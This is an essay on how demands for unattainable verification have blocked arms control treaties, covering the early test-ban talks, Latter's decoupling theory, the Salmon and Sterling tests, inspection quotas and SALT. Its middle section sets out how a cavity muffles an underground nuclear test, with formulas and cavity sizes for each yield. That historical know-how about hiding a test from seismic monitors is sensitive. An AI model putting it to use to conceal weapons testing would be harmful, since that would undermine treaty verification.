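# Unattainable Verification Demands as a Way to Defeat Arms Control Treaties

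## How a demand for verification can block a treaty

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or to stop testing them. Since the first talks on controlling the atomic bomb in 1946, negotiators have had to settle how each side would verify the other's compliance. In the United States, that question has often decided whether a treaty succeeded or failed. Supporters of arms control have long accused opponents of demanding proof of compliance that no treaty could supply, in order to defeat agreements they dislike for other reasons. Opponents answer that nobody could check compliance with the treaties in question well enough to make them safe. Most of the treaties have since ended, but the dispute continues. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) notes that by April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty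 between the two largest nuclear powers had expired with nothing to replace it. An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would raise the same question of verification, and its opponents could make the same argument.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence of what another state is doing, by satellite, sensor, inspection or declared data. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. The difference matters for this dispute, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. Drawing on a career in US delegations to missile and test-ban talks, Ifft (2014) makes the same distinction in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* and describes verification as a judgement that governments make at the political level.

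In *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass (1985) divides the verification process into stages. For example, when a seismograph records a tremor under a known test site, a computer cleans up the signal and a seismologist judges whether it looks more like an earthquake or an explosion. Intelligence officers then add other evidence, perhaps satellite photographs, and estimate the probability that the event was a forbidden test. Ministers decide how much it matters and what to do. Political judgement counts for more at each stage, and Krass expects people to agree fairly easily on what the evidence contains but much less easily on what it means. So a senator who asks for "better verification" may want more sensors, which engineers can supply, or may simply be interpreting the same evidence more harshly, which engineers can't change.

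### Why certainty is out of reach

Every sensor has a threshold, a signal strength below which it registers nothing useful. A seismograph picks up constant background noise, and its chance of detecting an explosion depends on how far the signal rises above that noise. Better instruments, and more of them closer to the source, lower the threshold but don't remove it. Tuning the equipment to fainter signals also produces more false alarms, innocent events that look like violations, and Krass treats that trade-off as unavoidable. A violator can also weaken the signal, for instance by setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity (decoupling). A treaty that bans an activity at any scale therefore always bans some instances that nobody can detect. The chance of undetected cheating that remains after all agreed monitoring is called the residual uncertainty.

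Under treaties that limit the number of weapons, inspectors can confirm that a declared missile is where its owner said it was, but they cannot search a whole country for an undeclared one. Ifft thinks the world's record with verification is mostly good, but he calls it unreasonable to expect anyone to certify with complete confidence that no hidden nuclear weapons exist anywhere. He recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though inspectors there had unlimited access and Scuds are large.

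Krass often encountered one maxim in the more conservative American writing on verification: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." By definition, this is true of any country, however closely it is monitored. The maxim is a fair warning that finding no violations is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected them. But someone who reasons from the maxim alone wants proof that no cheating exists, and more monitoring cannot bring that proof any closer.

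If some cheating will always go undetected, the useful question is how much it could matter. A militarily significant violation is cheating large enough to change the military balance or to require a response. Many breaches fall short of that, such as the mistakes in declarations, missed reporting deadlines and errors by field commanders unfamiliar with the treaty's details that Ifft mentions. Krass concluded from forty years of negotiations that the only standard that could keep a verification system working was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The US government used a standard of this kind, called "adequate" verification, in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration replaced it with one it called "effective".

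Military significance is a workable standard for verification, but a politically awkward one. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Under it, monitoring was good enough if it would probably catch secret production of more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. About one per cent a year, or roughly a tonne of plutonium, could therefore go undetected, which Krass estimated would yield at least 1,000 extra weapons annually. This might not have shifted the balance between the arsenals of the 1980s, and a cheat would still have had to build the weapons and their delivery systems in secret. But Harold Brown, who had been President Carter's defence secretary, saw that a president who called that many illicit bombs a year "adequate" could expect to read about it on the front page of the *New York Times*. Opponents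 of a treaty can exploit the gap between what is militarily tolerable and what a president can defend in public.

### What repeated chances of detection add up to

Imperfect monitoring may still deter, because a cheat often has to cheat more than once. Let *p* be the chance of catching any one violation, so that the chance of missing it is 1 − *p*. If a state commits *n* violations, and the outcome of each is independent of the others, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

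1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of detecting each violation, *p*, is 30 per cent, the chance of missing all five of five violations is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance of catching at least one is about 83 per cent. That chance rises to 97 per cent with ten violations and 99.9 per cent with twenty, but it never reaches 100 per cent.

Krass asked whether a treaty needs a 90 per cent chance of detection or whether 30 per cent would be enough to deter a violator. The two standards are closer than they sound if a state cheats repeatedly, since a 30 per cent chance of detecting each of seven independent violations gives monitors a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one. Whether that deters the state depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that discovery would deprive it of any gain from the whole series and bring a further penalty. If the chance of detection over the series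 is 83 per cent, cheating leaves the state worse off on average once the penalty exceeds about a fifth of the gain. If the chance is 30 per cent, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. Krass doubted that anyone could honestly quantify either the gain or the penalty, so the arithmetic is best read as showing the direction of the effect.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the cheat's hiding method has a 70 per cent chance of working every time and a 30 per cent chance of failing every time, each violation still has a 30 per cent chance of discovery. But the five violations now succeed or fail together, so the chance of catching any of them is also 30 per cent. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the method works perfectly, and each violation otherwise has a 60 per cent chance of discovery, the average is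 again 30 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of five violations is then just under 50 per cent, and further violations cannot raise it above 50. Dependence can also help the monitors, because one suspicious event draws attention to the next. The formula does not help where a single hidden violation would give the cheat everything it wanted.

### Thirty-four votes

Residual uncertainty matters more in politics because the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting on a treaty, not just a majority. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Presidents have sometimes avoided this rule by submitting an agreement to both houses of Congress for simple majorities, as Nixon did with the 1972 interim limits on missiles, but Congress has resisted the practice for arms control.

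Opponents need only 34 of the 100 senators to block a treaty. If 25 would vote against any limit on American weapons, they need nine more. Those nine may well support arms control in general and say so to their voters, but they can vote no without contradicting themselves by arguing that this particular treaty cannot be verified. Krass observes that presidents must often tailor treaties to the worries of a few influential senators, and that these worries very often concern verification.

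Secrecy makes the argument hard to answer. *Politics of verification*, a 1985 article in the *World Policy Journal*, notes that almost all the relevant evidence is classified, so the public cannot judge for itself. The article faults treaty supporters for boasting of satellites that could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents for producing long lists of violations and frightening scenarios of future ones.

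### The accusation

The charge of bad faith is older than most arms control treaties. *The diplomacy of disarmament* (Nogee, 1960) reviewed fifteen years of East-West talks and found that each side repeatedly offered packages that had wide popular appeal but included at least one feature the other side could not possibly accept. Nogee called this feature the "joker". When the other side refused, the proposer could tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament altogether. When a joker stopped working, the side that had used it replaced it with another, so the two sides seemed to draw closer without ever agreeing.

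One of his examples is troop numbers. In 1952 the Western powers proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the largest armies. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly those figures, on condition that states close their military bases on foreign soil, which would have meant the end of NATO. In 1956 Soviet delegates pressed the old figure again, but the United States rejected it and asked for 2.5 million. *The Politics of Disarmament* (Spanier and Nogee, 1962) includes the idea in its subtitle, "A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship". *Disarmament Prospects* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports that Harold Stassen, who had negotiated for President Eisenhower, also described diplomats on both sides submitting very complex proposals that they knew the other side would eventually find unacceptable.

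This is good evidence that governments make offers in order to have them refused, but weaker evidence about verification in particular. Many of Nogee's jokers concern bases or troop levels rather than verification. He also thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones, and he was describing diplomacy between states, not votes in the Senate.

Krass wrote that it had never been clear how far concerns about verification reflected a real wish for lasting agreements, and how far they were "a convenient device for prolonging negotiations and preventing agreement". His strongest example comes from the missile talks that began in 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, recorded an instruction from President Nixon to raise on-site inspection (visits by foreign inspectors) if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. Smith added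 that Nixon must have known the condition had little or no chance of being accepted. Krass's second example is the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. He cited one analysis which found that many officials involved opposed any such ban, and other analyses which made a strong case that it would be highly verifiable.

During the negotiation of the chemical weapons treaty, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote that debates over verification usually stand in for larger political issues. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) studied the 1980s renegotiation of two nuclear testing treaties and concluded that it showed how people can misuse technical arguments for a political agenda.

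In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (1999) explains disputes over verification without assuming bad faith. States want both military strength and mutual restraint, and people inside each state weigh the two differently. The terms of verification emerge from compromises and coalitions among them. On this view, political agreement rather than technical measurement determines how much verification is enough. A demand for more can therefore be an ordinary negotiating position, and it becomes a blocking tactic only if no settlement would satisfy the person making it.

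### The sceptics' case

The sceptics argue that a treaty nobody can check binds only the honest side. Much of the support for this argument comes from their accusers' own books. Krass lists the open sources from which a foreign government could learn about American forces: budget documents, congressional hearings, trade journals, press investigations and leaks. Very little such information came out of the Soviet Union, so a secret violation would have been harder to hide in the United States. Identical promises can therefore burden the two parties unequally, and the party that keeps them may give up something real. The Stimson Center noted that under a chemical weapons ban American forces could no longer answer a chemical attack in kind.

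Large-scale cheating has also occurred. Ifft, a supporter of arms control, recounts that the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production was discovered because a leak killed people living nearby. Inspectors uncovered most of Iraq's forbidden weapons work only after the 1991 Gulf War gave them access, and a dissident group, not an inspector, exposed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. He also calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of the whole system. Detecting violations "in time to respond" is of little use if governments then fail to respond. Such distrust was also widespread. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, cited a poll in which 65 per cent of respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

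Harold Brown gave the main reply to the sceptics, which was that the United States had to track Soviet nuclear forces with or without a treaty, so refusing one would not make hidden weapons any easier to find. A treaty with some undetected cheating should be compared with no treaty, which would let the other side openly build whatever it likes. The sceptics' argument is strongest where a little hidden cheating would bring a large advantage and where complying means the honest side gives up something it needs. If neither condition holds, the remaining uncertainty is a weak reason to refuse a treaty.

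### Five tests

Since a real doubt and a pretext can take the same words, the evidence has to come from conduct. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the objector say beforehand what would suffice?
2. When the other side supplied it, did the objector's support follow?
3. Did the objector apply the same standard to agreements he or she liked?
4. Was verification the main objection?
5. Would the objector's own side accept the inspections it demanded?

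An objector who never says what verification would be sufficient can answer each concession with a new demand, because they have not committed to any terms. But they may have innocent reasons for not stating terms. A senator may not know enough seismology to name a figure, a negotiator may be holding one back, and new intelligence can change what seems sufficient.

The most revealing question is probably whether a state that demands verification supports the treaty once the other side gives way. That can be tested only when the other side does give way, and even then the record can be unclear. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered a package that included international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed it as a reversal of the Soviet line. Soon afterwards the United States broke off the talks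 and withdrew its own earlier positions, which looks damning in Krass's account. But according to Nogee, the same package demanded the closure of foreign bases, and the American delegate had also said that the inspection offer still fell short of minimum safety.

Uneven standards can also have a principled basis. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no verification provisions. The US arms control agency defended the ban in 1976, arguing that such weapons were of doubtful military use, so cheating would have little effect on the nuclear balance. It is sensible to match the strictness of monitoring to the danger. Applying different standards to two treaties therefore counts against an objector only when the dangers are similar. The Soviet anthrax programme suggests that the agency took the danger of biological weapons too lightly.

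Krass noticed that an article against a nuclear test ban by a scientist at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argued from military security and technical progress and did not mention verification. If opponents drop verification from their case when the audience changes, it was probably not a main reason for their opposition. It may still be a sound objection, and people are entitled to more than one.

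A senator once suggested to William Colby, a former head of the CIA, that the United States would probably not want communist inspectors running around its defence plants. Colby replied that he was not sure the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. An objector who had never considered how inspections would affect companies like Lockheed would fail this test through carelessness rather than deceit.

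A sincere objector can fail any of the five, so a single failure proves little, but several together are harder to explain away. Mixed motives are common, partly because a government is made up of many people. Nogee allowed that some jokers were bargaining points the proposing government would have traded away, and that others were left over from unsettled quarrels inside that government, where one office wanted the treaty and another wanted a clause that would defeat it. Krass judged that posturing accounted for part of both the excessive American demands for inspection and the excessive Soviet resistance to them. He did not think anyone could measure how large a part, and he believed that there was an honest disagreement underneath.

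## The first test-ban talks and the theory of hidden explosions, 1946 to 1966

The disagreement that Krass found beneath the posturing goes back to June 1946. On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would hand over control of its atomic work in stages, as the authority became able to take it on. Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative, in which states would ban atomic weapons first and then work out how to verify the ban. Krass thinks both governments meant what they said. The Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without controls, while the Soviets thought that inspecting a country before it had agreed to disarm was espionage.

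The Soviet fear had a practical basis, because a photograph that confirms the absence of a forbidden missile base also shows where the permitted ones are. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 called for the two countries to exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft fly freely overhead. American documents from the period show that senior officials seriously feared a Soviet surprise attack, which overflights might have made less likely. They also show that American bombers had enough weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate target information, which overflights would have supplied. Moscow therefore had a sound military reason to refuse, and many people believed that Washington made the offer expecting a refusal. Krass reports that belief, but he does not regard the offer as only espionage or the refusal as only obstruction.

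### The experts' network

By the late 1950s fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had alarmed the public, and in July 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to design a monitoring system for a test ban. They thought tests in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because a well-buried explosion releases no debris to collect and shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The scientists could tell the two apart only by the direction in which the ground first moved, which background noise can easily hide. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every seismic station, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others.

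The meeting, known as the Conference of Experts, settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes that all the underground estimates drew on a single nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada in September 1957.

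In January 1959, about two months into negotiations on the experts' plan, the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the plan was too optimistic. Further underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 had suggested that an explosion of a given size produced a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would resemble it. First movement was also harder to read. The network's limit now looked closer to 20 kilotons than to 5. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the strength of each explosion's signal and the quality of the network, and these errors compounded.

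Some American scientists had doubts at the time. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew the number of small earthquakes well enough for the new data to change much (quoted in Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). He thought the United States had probably overemphasised the issue.

The Soviet scientists were no more detached. When the two sides met again in November 1959, the Soviet scientists apparently had orders to accept nothing that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. They objected that the Nevada instruments differed from those the experts had recommended. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. Within eight hours they recorded a small earthquake. The Soviet version showed the first movement considerably less clearly than the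 American one, but the Soviet scientists kept to their objection.

### The big hole

Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, complained that the experts had not considered deliberate evasion. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had written a book on nuclear weapons with Teller in 1958. Early in 1959 Latter calculated that decoupling an explosion, by setting it off in a large and deep enough cavity, could make its seismic signal as much as 300 times weaker.

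Teller took the idea to the public in a speech printed as *The Goal of Peace* (1960) in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that a cavity could make an explosion look a hundred times smaller, and that an inconspicuous hole could hide 100 kilotons at a cost that was modest by the standards of nuclear testing. He concluded that no technical method could police a test ban, and he urged the United States to go on testing underground and in space.

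The physicist Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, explained the theory to the Soviet delegation with Latter. He later said the task had left him "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. He also had to admit that his own earlier calculations were wrong. The Soviet scientists seemed stunned, tried several counter-arguments and then conceded that the theory was sound, though not that anyone could make it work. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. The obvious answer is that people who design a monitoring system need to know how a cheat would try to beat it. Bethe had already done some of this work with Harold Brown, the future defence secretary. *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, their secret paper, warned that burying a test might be the most effective way to conceal it.

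### How a cavity muffles an explosion

When a nuclear device goes off in solid contact with rock (a tamped explosion), it vaporises the nearest rock, melts and crushes the next layer and cracks the rock beyond that. This broken rock moves outward and stays there. Farther out, the pressure is low enough for the rock to behave elastically, giving under the push and then springing back. The strength of the seismic signal detected at a distance depends on how far the broken zone pushes this elastic rock outward.

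A large cavity puts air between the device and the rock. The explosion heats the air, which then presses on the whole wall. Once the first shock has died down, the pressure is roughly

*p* = (γ − 1)*E* / *V*

where *E* is the energy released, *V* is the volume of the cavity and γ is a property of the hot gas, here about 1.2. Doubling the volume halves the pressure. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure stays too low to crush or crack the wall, which flexes and returns. The volume by which the wall bulges outward is then

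Δ*V* = 3*pV* / 4μ = 3(γ − 1)*E* / 4μ

where μ is the stiffness of the rock. The size of the cavity has dropped out of the result. Digging a larger hole weakens the signal until the wall stops breaking, and any further digging gains nothing.

Deeper rock can take more pressure before it cracks, because the weight of the rock above squeezes the cavity wall and helps it resist a push from inside. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, called for about 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton at a depth of about one kilometre in salt. By the first formula, that keeps the pressure in the cavity near 120 atmospheres, a little over half the pressure from the salt above. The volume needed is proportional to the yield and roughly inversely proportional to the depth.

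| Yield | Volume needed in salt at 1 km | Diameter if spherical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 70,000 m³ | 51 m |
| 5 kilotons | 350,000 m³ | 87 m |
| 20 kilotons | 1.4 million m³ | 139 m |
| 100 kilotons | 7 million m³ | 237 m |

At half that depth, each volume doubles and each diameter grows by about a quarter.

Latter had some experimental support by March 1960. In Project Cowboy, American researchers set off conventional charges of up to 2,000 pounds in two salt cavities, 12 and 30 feet across. Tamped charges, which were packed tightly into the salt, made a signal about 120 times stronger than equal charges in a cavity large enough for its wall to stay elastic. Latter still put the factor for a nuclear test at 300. He was comparing an explosion in a salt cavity with a tamped one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada site, and he believed that tuff gave two or three times the signal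 of salt. Undersized cavities also weakened the signal. When the pressure was about 15 times too high for the wall to stay elastic, the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to 30. Latter concluded that a 20-kiloton explosion could go undetected by the experts' network in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

In December 1961 a United States test contradicted the comparison with tuff. Gnome, a 3-kiloton tamped explosion in New Mexico salt, produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton explosion in tuff had. If signals from explosions in salt are at least as strong as those in tuff, the extra factor of two or three disappears and Latter's figure of 300 falls to 120 or less.

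His theory covered both salt and hard rock, but building a cavity in one is very different from building it in the other. Salt dissolves, so engineers can hollow it out by pumping water down a borehole and bringing up the brine. Salt also has few open cracks and slowly flows to close those that form, which helps contain radioactive gas, but the same flow gradually closes deep cavities. Granite is stiffer, which by the second formula should weaken the signal further, but it has natural joints and can slip or leak along them at pressures that an unbroken block would withstand. Miners would also have to blast out the cavity and hide the waste rock, about 185,000 tonnes for a one-kiloton explosion at a depth of one kilometre.

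### Salmon and Sterling

The United States first tested the theory with nuclear explosions after the negotiations had ended. On 22 October 1964 it fired Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, about 830 metres down in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salmon left a roughly spherical cavity about 34 metres across. On 3 December 1966 engineers set off a second device, the 0.38-kiloton Sterling, inside that cavity. After allowing for the difference in yield, scientists measured a decoupling factor of about 70.

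A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Salmon's cavity had a volume of about 20,000 cubic metres, or 3,800 per kiloton. For salt of typical stiffness, the second formula gives an outward bulge of about 45 cubic metres per kiloton. The first volume per kiloton is a little over 80 times the second.

Latter was right about the principle, but his figure of 300 was about four times too high. A factor of 70 still makes a 5-kiloton explosion look like one of about 70 tons. Opponents of a comprehensive ban relied on decoupling again in the Senate in 1999.

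Sterling is weaker evidence that a state could do this in secret. Its engineers reused a cavity made by a much larger explosion that was far from hidden. The original programme had included a purpose-built cavity for a 100-ton shot, which planners expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the programme had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. They take this as a sign of how difficult a decoupled test is even when nobody has to hide it. By Latter's rule, Teller's inconspicuous hole for 100 kilotons would have needed about 350 times the volume of Sterling's cavity.

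### Seven or three

Much of the diplomacy instead concerned how many unexplained tremors foreigners could inspect on site. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons, and to inspect a share of the unidentified events above that level. A 30 per cent share would have meant about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. That July the Soviet Union offered three. It regarded the quota as a political matter and maintained that inspections were unnecessary anyway.

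Better seismology then reduced the number of inspections the United States asked for. Vela, a large research programme, found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100, and that perhaps 10 to 15 events would remain unidentified. By late 1962 Washington was asking for eight to ten inspections, and in February 1963 it asked for seven. No calculation singled out seven, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was reportedly willing to accept six, while Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought five enough. William Foster, who led the American side in the talks, argued that a country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year to keep deterring violations. With a quota of three, that left only one for most of the year.

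Khrushchev's figure of three inspections was the number he thought the US Senate required. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections in November 1961. In October 1962 Wiesner told a Soviet scientist that if Moscow would again accept a small number, Washington could probably lower its own. Around the same time the American ambassador to the talks, Arthur Dean, discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who understood him to say two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to Jacobson and Stein, Khrushchev told his Council of Ministers that three inspections would secure a treaty, offered Kennedy two or three in December, and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. By his own account, he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

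Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. That is fair, although the American figure at least started from a count of earthquakes.

Suppose that 12 events a year stayed unidentified and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose events at random would go to the right place 25 per cent of the time with three inspections a year and 58 per cent with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But a Stanford Research Institute study had found that inspectors at the right place would have a relatively small chance of recovering radioactive debris. If that chance was one in five, inspectors choosing at random would recover debris 5 per cent of the time with three inspections and 12 per cent with seven. Even so, the risk of discovery might have deterred a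 government with a great deal to lose.

Neither quota addressed the possibility of a test hidden in Latter's cavity. Inspectors could visit only events that seismographs had recorded, and a well-muffled explosion might leave no record. Anyone worried mainly about such tests would have had little reason to prefer seven inspections to three, or to be satisfied with 20.

The two governments also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. The United States wanted to settle how large the search area would be, who would be on the team and when the team could drill. The Soviet Union would not discuss these points until the Americans had accepted its number, and it accused them of using technical detail to delay a treaty. Many American officials took the refusal as a sign that agreeing on a number would not have produced a treaty.

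On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. Each side could monitor such a ban without on-site inspections, using national technical means such as its own satellites, radars, listening posts and seismic stations. American negotiators in Moscow tried once more for a comprehensive ban but gave up within days. The three nuclear powers initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests stayed legal because Washington insisted on inspections to verify any ban on them. Leaving them out also suited people who wanted to keep developing weapons, since, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes, the United States could continue its programme with underground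 tests alone. Nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### The gap and the people who pressed it

Seismic detection did have real gaps. The Gnome explosion took place about 350 metres underground, but seismologists working from its signals estimated a depth of about 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that the Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules would have barred inspectors from the true site. The Soviet Union had given Americans another reason for caution in September 1961, when it ended a three-year pause in testing with a huge series of explosions that it had plainly been preparing during the talks. The tests broke no treaty, and Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume, but they showed how much a state could prepare without being noticed.

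People who wanted testing to continue also made the gap look wider than it was. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it changed the distance to about 2,300 miles. A study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that 21 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, partly because it included large airfields and hired icebreakers. Officials discarded the study within weeks. Supporters of a ban made mistakes too. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists who advised Eisenhower in 1958 were too confident about monitoring because they hoped for a more orderly world, although later experiments largely bore them out. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States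 had wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had proposed.

The timing of some objections is also suspicious. In 1962 several members of Congress largely ignored the softer American terms because they were sure the Soviet Union would refuse them. After Khrushchev's letter made a treaty look possible, Representative Craig Hosmer called on Kennedy to return to the 1958 terms, apparently 20 inspections and 19 internationally staffed stations on Soviet soil, and make them non-negotiable. Scientists who wrote papers for his committee argued both that the United States could not police a ban and that it needed more tests to develop new weapons.

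Teller's statements are the clearest case. In his 1960 speech he promised to support a treaty banning any kind of test that monitors could reliably check, and he suggested that the United States could stop testing in the atmosphere even without one. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, which monitors could check, but Teller urged the Senate to reject it, arguing that the United States needed such tests to study the effects of nuclear weapons. The Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 may have changed his mind. But much later, in the interview *A ban on testing*, he recalled that he had doubted the whole idea at the time because he thought people should not give up the knowledge that testing brings, an objection that applies to any test ban, however well monitored.

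Bethe accepted the same physics but reached the opposite conclusion because he thought a hidden test would be worth little. In January 1962, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*, he told an audience that scientists already knew so much about atomic weapons that they had little left to learn from tests. If he was right, a few small undetected explosions would not have been militarily significant, and modest monitoring would have been enough. But even a few would have mattered if Teller was right that new tests could transform the arsenal, and seismology could not settle their disagreement about the value of testing.

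Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, believes that a comprehensive ban might have been possible if the United States had accepted fewer inspections. The Soviet Union might well have signed one, but Senate approval is more doubtful. Richards and Zavales think that a comprehensive treaty would have lacked the votes even if the two countries had agreed on the number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose support Kennedy considered essential, backed even the limited treaty only on four conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests. No comprehensive ban could have met that condition, however many inspectors it allowed into the Soviet Union.

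## SALT II and the standard of adequate verification, 1969 to 1980

The test-ban talks had stalled over visits by foreign inspectors to Soviet territory. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, avoided much of that problem by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. Silos take a long time to dig and need control buildings nearby, and the Soviets built their missile submarines, which were more than 300 feet long, at a few known shipyards.

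The Mershon Center's *SALT II: Verification* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University, describes how the United States used satellites for verification. Satellites first surveyed wide areas, and analysts then chose places to photograph again from a lower orbit. The satellites dropped exposed film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. Infrared sensors worked at night and could detect objects through some camouflage, while radar worked through cloud. From 100 miles up, the best cameras could make out details of between six inches and a foot, which is about as fine as the atmosphere allows. That was enough to see a missile silo, which is several metres wide, though Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists exaggerated and claimed that the cameras could capture a golf ball in Bennett and Kupperman (1979), *The Battle over Verification*, a pair of opposing newspaper articles.

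In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union but, as the Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* notes, did not limit warheads. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. A declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, warned that this approach tempts negotiators to limit what they can verify, even when other things matter more for stability.

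### The wording of the adequate standard

Nixon set out his standard in a July 1969 letter to Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator (*Letter From President Nixon to the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). He would accept limits only if the United States could detect a Soviet failure to comply "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He did not expect complete assurance, but "the margin of uncertainty must be reasonable", and he would decide himself what was reasonable. He also wanted persuasive public evidence of Soviet compliance, as well as evidence of any violation, so that no later president would inherit a dispute over compliance.

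Carter's officials kept the same idea. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979) collected statements from both sides of the debate. In one, Carter told Congress that if the Soviet Union cheated in a way that might affect the strategic balance, the United States would "discover it in time to respond fully and effectively". George Seignious, the director of the arms control agency, was confident of detecting any violation that posed "a significant military risk".

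These statements don't define how large a violation must be to be significant, or how much warning is enough. Nixon reserved that judgement for himself, but any 34 senators could judge differently and block a treaty.

### Nixon and the multiple-warhead ban

When Nixon wrote to Smith, the United States was testing missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but radar could count them as they separated during a flight test. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven such tests of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next year, while the Soviet Union had not begun. Satellites and radar could therefore have monitored a ban on testing if the two sides had agreed to it quickly. Once a country had finished its tests, only inspectors could confirm that its deployed missiles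 carried a single warhead.

Archival evidence supports Smith's recollection that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a MIRV ban. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, concludes that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger attached inspections to their own proposal for a ban in April 1970 to make sure the Soviet Union would refuse it. They needed a proposal because Congress was pressing for restraint, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new strategic deployments. Nixon had privately told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

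The American proposal banned testing and deployment but not production, which suited the United States because it had almost finished its tests. The Soviet reply banned production and deployment but not testing, and allowed no inspectors. It would have let the Soviet Union catch up, and the production ban could not have been verified by satellite.

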